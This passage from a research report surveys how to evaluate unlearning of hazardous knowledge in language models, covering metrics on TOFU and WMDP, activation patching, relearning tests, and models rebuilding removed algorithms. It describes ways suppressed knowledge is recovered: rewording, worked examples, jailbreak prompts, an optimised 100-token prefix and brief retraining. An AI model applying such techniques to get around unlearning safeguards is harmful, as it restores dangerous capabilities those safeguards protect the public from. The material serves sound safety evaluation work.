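RA² had a smaller advantage when models wrote out their answers. After a WMDP question, the original model scored 27.9 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, RA² scored 21.0 and RMU scored 18.1. A virologist's conversation could easily contain the terms that disrupt these models, though few users will ask about a bioweapon just before an algebra problem.

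BLUR also includes joined questions, which put a forbidden question and a harmless one in the same prompt. Hu and colleagues measured how much the unlearned model's answer to the harmless question overlapped with the original model's. For gradient ascent on WMDP, the overlap was 23% when they asked the harmless question alone and 6% when they joined the two. The drop probably overstates the damage, because even an undamaged model might answer more briefly when asked two questions, and they don't report the original model's overlap on the joined questions. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how an unlearned model should behave.

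Refusals need a different measure, and *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* bases one on *ConceptGuard*'s pairs of harmful and benign questions. Its unlearning method confines changes to directions in the model's activations that the model uses little when processing benign questions. Its "boundary accuracy" is the share of 519 benign questions that a model doesn't refuse, whether or not the answers are correct. After unlearning, one version of IBM's Granite model refused almost none of these questions, scoring 99.8%, even though its MMLU accuracy had fallen from 52.4% to 32.3%.

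A refusal counts as a false removal only if the original model answered the question, since some models refuse benign biology questions before any unlearning.

Lost knowledge is the hardest of the three to establish, because a model that has knowledge but isn't using it can score almost as low as one that has lost it. ELM lowered Zephyr's score on the biology boundary questions to 28%. The score rose to 93% when Diamant and colleagues put other boundary questions and their answers before each question, so the model had kept most of the knowledge.

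The same examples lowered the scores of the other four methods. RMU fell from 47% to 25% and SimNPO from 67% to 25%, possibly because the examples contained words that disrupted the models. Adding examples can therefore show that knowledge has survived, but the knowledge may still be there when the examples don't help.

A relearning test on benign questions would give stronger evidence of loss. If the unlearned model relearns the answers no faster than a model that never knew them, the knowledge is probably gone. Ko and colleagues' repairs come closest to this test, but without a model that never knew the answers for comparison, we can't tell whether the repaired model recovered old knowledge or learned it again.

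An evaluator could repeat each question the model failed, first without hazard-related words and then with worked examples, and record refusals separately. If the model passes either version, it still has the knowledge. If it fails both, the evaluator can report a probable loss and run a relearning test on the most important items.

### Changes that are not damage

The false removal rate counts a changed answer as an error only if it misses the pass mark. Some other measures count any change in a model as a loss, even when the new answer is still correct or better than the original.

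The baseline is harder to choose when someone trains the model again after unlearning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that stop later training from restoring removed knowledge. Such a defence simulates the later training, penalises the model if the removed knowledge returns, and uses a reference to preserve the model's other behaviour. If that reference is the model before the simulated training, the defence treats everything useful the model learns in that training as damage to be reversed.

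They solve this by giving the reference the same simulated training. Changes from the training then appear in both models and cancel out, leaving only those caused by the defence. They compared the two references on a Llama model that had unlearned facts about fictional authors. They trained it after release to sort news stories by topic.

| Version | Score on facts to keep | Removed facts recovered after an attack | Accuracy on the new task |
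|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.4 | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Reference without the training | 93.1 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Reference with the same training | 92.9 | 25.0 | 85.2% |

(The attack retrained the model on a tenth of the removed facts, then tested it on the rest.)

The two defended models perform almost equally on the facts they were meant to keep and on resistance to the attack. They differ by six points on the new task because the unchanged reference had made one of them worse at learning. A test of current abilities wouldn't reveal that loss.

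A developer who releases a model for others to adapt needs the model to be able to learn. This ability can be defined as a capability item. For example, the task would be sorting news stories, the elicitation method would include a fixed amount of training, and the pass mark would be a minimum accuracy after that training.

### Rarely used but important capabilities

Debloaters often deleted error handlers because ordinary tests never reached them. The closest counterpart in a model may be knowledge that people rarely ask for but urgently need when they do, such as how to recognise a poisoning. This comparison is this report's own inference, and none of the studies above tested it directly.

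Recognising a poisoning depends on knowing what a toxin does to the body, and texts about chemical weapons and illegal drugs contain the same information. This skill therefore falls in the area where damage was greatest, as measured by the boundary and adjacent questions. A broad exam probably includes few questions about poisoning, and ordinary users rarely ask them, so a developer might not notice the loss for a long time.

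Two of the failures that Ko and colleagues found involved safety questions. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here". When asked how to dispose of dangerous chemicals, the LLMU model started to discuss the history of the word "India". Because the researchers were searching for failures, these examples show that unlearning can damage safety knowledge but not how often it does.

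Tests can miss knowledge needed only in emergencies, just as they can miss error handlers. Evaluators can fill this gap by deliberately including emergencies in the needed set, much as fault injection forces a program to handle rare failures. A better test could have saved many of the handlers, but unlearning damages useful knowledge because that knowledge is close to the target, and the attempted repairs showed that adding it to the retain set may not be enough.

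One test item might describe a child's symptoms and what was in the kitchen cupboard without naming a poison, and a second might add the poison's name. If the model passes only the first, the name probably triggered the failure. Graders should pass an answer only if its advice is correct, because most people would look elsewhere for help if they got gibberish but might trust a fluent wrong answer.

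## Measuring dangerous capability that unlearning leaves behind

An unlearned model can fail a dangerous question and still have the capability that the question was meant to test. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, makes a harmless example. If a developer tries to remove it from a model, it can survive in three ways:

- The model still explains the algorithm, perhaps only when somebody words the request differently.
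- The model gives no useful answer, but its weights still hold the algorithm, so a little further training brings it back. This is suppression.
- The weights no longer hold the algorithm, but the model works it out again from what it knows about networks and programming. This is rebuilding.

A low score on the forget questions shows only that the model doesn't answer those questions correctly as worded. Suppressed and erased knowledge both produce a low score, and a direct question gives a model little chance to reason its way to an answer.

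A model can score low on knowledge that it will still state when prompted differently. Doshi and Stickland (2024) reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that simply rewording the questions or adding five worked examples could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%. On four-option questions such as WMDP's, a starting accuracy that low would be well below the 25% expected from guessing, which would suggest that unlearning had disrupted how the model responds.

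Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for these models as preventing them from revealing or indirectly reconstructing the forgotten information in that reasoning. A test that scores only final answers would miss both kinds of leak, so evaluators have to check the reasoning too.

### Testing the metrics on models with known contents

Suppression is hard to detect because nobody can look up what a model's weights contain. *OpenUnlearning* therefore tests the metrics on models whose training the researchers controlled. They used a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 400 questions and answers from the TOFU benchmark about made-up authors.

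The researchers trained 30 models on material that included these facts, either as the original questions and answers, as paraphrases or as biographies. They trained another 30 without the facts. The material for this second group covered TOFU's other authors, and for some models it also included the same questions with wrong answers or biographies of real celebrities. The models in each group also differed in learning rate and length of training. Some models without the facts had learned the same style of answer, so a good metric has to respond to the facts themselves.

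They scored all 60 models with each metric and calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. They call this the metric's faithfulness.

ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, scored 0.79, meaning it ranked the two models correctly in about 711 of the 900 possible pairs. It is weak because it also counts matches on ordinary words. If the correct answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa" and a model gives a different name in the same sentence, five of the seven words still match.

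The researchers also tested whether a metric's result still holds after the model is changed. They started with about 400 models, unlearned with eight methods. For each metric, they kept the models that scored as unlearned and had lost no more than 20% of their general ability. They then changed these models in two ways.

One test was quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, in this case 4 bits. Quantization adds no information about the authors, so if the score rises afterwards, the facts were probably still in the weights. The other test was relearning, a single pass of training on the forgotten facts. A reference model that had never seen the facts received the same training.

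Quantization robustness = score before / score after, limited to at most 1

Relearning robustness = reference model's gain / unlearned model's gain, limited to at most 1

(The paper's own definitions seem to swap "before" and "after", which would reward a metric whose score rises after quantization.)

Suppose relearning raises the reference model's score from 0.30 to 0.45 and the unlearned model's from 0.30 to 0.60. The unlearned model gained twice as much, so the relearning robustness is 0.5. ROUGE's robustness score was 0.93 for quantization but only 0.48 for relearning. Many models that counted as unlearned by their ROUGE scores regained the facts much faster than a model that had never known them.

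| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | Share of the answer's tokens predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
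| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | ROUGE on reworded material | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | Probability of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ZLib | Familiarity of the text, adjusted for how far it compresses | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | Overlap with the right answer's wording | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
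| Jailbreak ROUGE | ROUGE with a prompt meant to get past refusals | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Min-K | Familiarity, from the least likely words | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Loss | Familiarity, from all the words | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Min-K++ | A standardised version of Min-K | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

(The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, where robustness is itself the harmonic mean of the two tests.)

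No metric does well on everything. Truth ratio is the best at separating the two groups of models, but it often passes models that then relearn quickly. Paraphrased probability has the opposite pattern. The four familiarity metrics, which are membership attacks, separate the groups well but often give a different result after the model is quantized. Small differences in faithfulness mean little, because 60 models are a small sample. If the models were independent, the margin of error on ROUGE's score of 0.79 would be about 0.12 (calculated for this reference).

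*OpenUnlearning* also shows why an evaluator shouldn't simply prefer the model with the highest forgetting score. The reference model scored 0.31 for forgetting, while GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on retain data, scored 0.97. GradDiff ranked first of the eight methods when the researchers combined forgetting with general ability, but last when they added privacy tests that compare each model with the reference.

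### Measuring knowledge in the activations

All 12 metrics rely on a model's outputs, which suppression changes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes the unlearning depth score (UDS), which tests activations instead, using the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model.

All three models process the same question and answer. At one layer, the researchers replace the original model's activations with the reference model's, at the positions where the model predicts the answer. They measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls, a quantity written D_ref. A large D_ref means the original model holds knowledge at that layer that the reference model lacks. They repeat the swap with the unlearned model's activations to get D_unl.

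Erasure at a layer = D_unl / D_ref, limited to between 0 and 1

UDS = the sum of (D_ref × erasure) / the sum of D_ref

The sums cover only layers where D_ref is above 0.05. The score is 1 if the unlearned model has lost the fact as completely as the reference, because its activations then degrade the prediction just as much. The score is close to 0 if the fact is still in its activations, because the original model's later layers can use it and the prediction barely changes.

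In one example the answer was "historical fiction", and the model had learned to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, the reference's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by 0.299, so erasure there was only 0.23. The UDS for the whole example was 0.21, whereas an older technique called the logit lens, which passes each layer's activations straight to the model's output stage, gave 0.80. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to unlearning, which they say had shifted the activations into a form that the output stage couldn't decode but the layers in between could still use.

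They compared UDS with 19 other metrics, using 60 models like those in *OpenUnlearning* and 150 unlearned ones. They also changed the robustness formulas in *OpenUnlearning*, which penalise a metric only when its score moves towards more knowledge. Under those formulas, quantization that merely garbles the model's answers doesn't affect a metric's robustness rating. The new formulas penalise changes in both directions, so the figures below aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

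| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Logit lens | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Extraction strength | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Exact memorization | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Four familiarity metrics, scaled to the reference | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.72 | 0.57–0.75 | 0.69–0.79 |
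| Four familiarity metrics, unscaled | 0.82–0.91 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.43–0.53 | 0.68–0.77 |
| Fisher (which weights most affect predictions) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| CKA (overall similarity of activations) | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

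The gap in faithfulness between UDS and truth ratio is too small to mean much with 60 models. The difference in relearning, 0.90 against 0.23, is much more convincing. UDS has an advantage over most of the other metrics because it uses a reference model and internal activations, but CKA and Fisher also use both, and they did poorly.

A UDS threshold of 0.77 best separated models that contained the facts from those that didn't. Lee and colleagues used other measures to pick the best version of each of the eight unlearning methods. Only two of these versions scored above 0.77, and the rest ranged from 0.25 to 0.74. By this standard, most of the methods left the facts recoverable even at their best settings.

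Average scores can hide large differences between types of question. One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and every other type. Evaluators of a dangerous capability should therefore report results for each type of question.

UDS can't show that a method removed too much, because the score stops at 1. That limit also means a high score might reflect disruption instead of erasure, since activations that a method has merely scrambled would spoil the original model's prediction too. Lee and colleagues don't test this possibility directly.

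The need for a reference model is a bigger obstacle with real hazards. In these experiments, the reference and the original started from the same Llama model, so their activations were probably arranged similarly. Models trained separately from scratch, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, don't share an arrangement, so swapping activations between them would probably ruin the prediction regardless of what they knew. Evaluators can skip the reference and use D_unl alone. The 150 models ranked almost identically with or without it (rank correlation 0.994), but D_unl alone gives no fixed point for "fully erased", so it can show which method removed more, but not whether either removed enough.

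### From made-up authors to real hazards

Made-up authors are useful because researchers can be sure which models were trained on text about them, whereas nobody can be as sure with a fact about a pathogen. But the results come from one small model and short factual answers, and it is doubtful how far they extend to a dangerous capability.

The ranking of metrics did not carry over when *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with a model that handles both images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first of 13 metrics, and a version of ROUGE came second. That version scored 0.87 for faithfulness and 0.96 for relearning, the test on which ROUGE had done badly with the text-only model. A metric's result on TOFU, good or bad, therefore does not settle how it will perform elsewhere.

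How a model learned the facts may matter too. TOFU's facts are added in a short extra round of training, whereas most dangerous knowledge comes from the main stage of training. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that tests on facts added later may overestimate how robust unlearning is. A method that erases facts about a made-up author might only suppress what a model learned from thousands of scientific papers.

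Capabilities also involve more than single facts. UDS measures the probability of a specific short answer, and Lee and colleagues leave open how to extend it to long answers or multi-step reasoning. A model that finds a flaw in a program can describe it correctly in many ways, so there is no single correct wording whose probability an evaluator could check.

The procedure carries over to hazards better than the scores do. Before trusting a metric on a hazard, evaluators could test it on models trained with and without material on that hazard, such as the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. There are far fewer than 60 such models, so the AUC would be rough. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* gets ground truth another way, by applying standard unlearning methods to two-layer networks whose weights researchers can read directly, to see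 whether the methods remove a concept or only inhibit its expression. These networks are much simpler than a language model, but they come closest to letting researchers inspect what is left, as debloaters can.

### Relearning as a measurement

A relearning test gives a model a fixed amount of further training and measures how much of the removed capability returns. A model can learn almost anything with enough training, so the result means little without the same test on a reference model.

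*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures relearning speed as a single number. It trains the unlearned model on the forget set for 100 passes, records the share of examples the model gets wrong after each pass, and adds up the 100 shares. A higher score means slower relearning. For example, a model that got everything wrong for five passes and everything right afterwards would score 5.

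A longer relearning delay isn't always better. If a reference model that never knew the material scores 20 and the unlearned model scores 40, the unlearned model learns the material more slowly, and its ability to learn may be damaged. That would be a false removal for anyone who wanted to adapt the model. Evaluators can check by teaching both models something new and unrelated. If the unlearned model is slow at that too, its slow relearning is little evidence that the knowledge has gone.

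Another weakness of testing a model on the examples it has just relearned is that it may simply have memorised them. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the removed facts into two groups that can't be guessed from each other, then training the model on one group and testing it on the other. If the weights no longer hold the second group, accuracy on it should stay low. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so the methods tested had mostly suppressed the facts rather than removed them.

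The graded measure k from earlier in this report can express the result as a false retention, using scores taken after relearning and the reference model's score as the floor. If the original model scores 80% after identical training, the unlearned model 70% and the reference model 45%, then k is 25/35, meaning about 71% of the original model's advantage over the reference survived. The unlearned model might have scored only 25% before that training, which would have looked like complete success.

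### When the test teaches the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a relearning test may itself put the knowledge into the model. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the others rose significantly. The model couldn't have known any of these authors beforehand, so the questions must share patterns that help it guess. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for returning knowledge.

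A relearning test can teach a model much of the capability it is meant to detect. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) retrained image classifiers without one class of picture, repeating this for ten classes. Each retrained model scored 0% on its missing class, which it had never seen, so any later improvement on that class came from the relearning test itself. After an existing relearning test, the models scored between 39% and 86%, with an average of 70%. After the paper's own test, they averaged 23%.

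Feng and colleagues suspect that prompts can teach answers too. Earlier researchers had found, by automated search, a string of 100 tokens that raised a model's score on WMDP's biology questions to about 55% when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information and that the correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits, so the string could contain the answers.

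That argument is weaker than the one about training because it shows how much the string could hold, not what it held. The researchers had chosen the string using fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to more than a thousand others unless those answers came from the model. Feng and colleagues support their case with a string chosen with the help of a model that had memorised the test, which raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. But they report no comparison with a string chosen without the memorised answers, so some of the gain could come from better handling of multiple-choice questions.

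Measured accuracy also depends on whether the evaluator scores the answer letter or the answer text that the model rates most likely. Feng and colleagues found that further training brought unlearned models back to about their original accuracy when scored by letter, but not when scored by text, especially for models unlearned with NPO. The string of tokens also gave 53.9% accuracy by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. Recovering accuracy on the letters shows that some trace of the knowledge remains, but an attacker would need the answer text.

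Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information a test supplies, and report results in several formats. They also suggest testing for memorised text, because a positive result is strong evidence that the information is present, though a negative result proves little.

Giving the reference model the same test answers the main objection more directly. Anything the test teaches should raise both models' scores, so only the difference counts as retention. In the image experiment, an unlearned model that scored 70% after the existing test would have a k of about zero, because the retrained models also averaged 70%. Splitting the facts into separate groups helps, but the Phi-1.5 experiment shows that facts that look independent can still share patterns, so the reference model is still needed.

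Without a reference model, evaluators can train the unlearned model on material unrelated to the hazard. Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore a model's earlier performance. Feng and colleagues cite a similar result by Łucki and colleagues, in which brief training on retain data raised an RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Harmless text can restore a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but it is very unlikely to supply the answers to hundreds of hazardous ones, so a large recovery is good evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed. A small recovery is weaker evidence of removal, because more training might have restored more.

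### Capabilities rebuilt from permitted knowledge

Even complete removal might not be enough, because a model can combine harmless knowledge into a dangerous capability. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that works out how to exploit a program from basic programming concepts. Testing whether the model can reproduce the removed material would miss this capability. Barez and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

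Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, measured what unlearning leaves behind when the knowledge removed is harmless. They made three models with 4 to 12 billion weights unlearn each of 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's. Another AI model checked the reasoning and final answers for traces of the algorithm and found none in 90% to 96% of responses, depending on which of the three was tested.

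They then gave each model programming problems that needed the missing algorithm, with a time limit that slower methods would exceed. Each model could run code, and after a failed attempt it received feedback from a copy of itself. For each algorithm, it made 128 attempts without a hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a step-by-step description.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step description | Algorithms recovered at least once without a hint |
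|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 10 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 6 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 11 of 20 |

(The percentages are the average share of successful attempts.)

Without a hint, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. Of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rated as easier, 11 were recovered by at least one model. No model recovered any of the 6 that the site rated as harder.

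These figures can't show how often the models really rebuilt an algorithm. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may not have removed everything and that some successes could be suppressed knowledge coming back, so they treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit. Some failures could also have other causes. Preventing the original models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, lowered recovery by 19% to 39%.

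A reference model that never saw Dijkstra's algorithm would help explain why an unlearned model can still solve the problem. If the reference model can solve it too, the unlearned model's success doesn't show that the unlearning method failed. Zhao and colleagues considered training such a reference model but judged it too expensive.

When a model rebuilds a dangerous capability from knowledge it was permitted to keep, the result still counts as a false retention under people's labels. A better unlearning method would not fix this, and removing the permitted knowledge too would add false removals. Developers who can distinguish rebuilding from incomplete removal can avoid spending months on a stronger method when no targeted knowledge is left to remove.

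Testing whether a model can rebuild an unlearned capability takes many attempts. Without a hint, Gemma recovered Prim's algorithm, which connects a set of points using the links with the lowest total weight, in only about 4 of 128 attempts. At that rate, a test with ten attempts would miss the capability 73% of the time. How long a model keeps trying within an attempt also matters. In one successful run, a model reached a solution like Dijkstra's algorithm only in the eleventh round. Without feedback, the models tended to write less after each failure and then give up.

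The result also depends on how much the user already knows. None of the three models recovered Pollard's rho, a method for factoring numbers, without a hint, but two of them succeeded in about 70% of attempts when given a step-by-step description. Such a description supplies most of the missing knowledge, so using it is closer to following instructions than to rebuilding the method. Evaluators should repeat the test for each new model, because a stronger one may work out from the same permitted knowledge what these small models could not.
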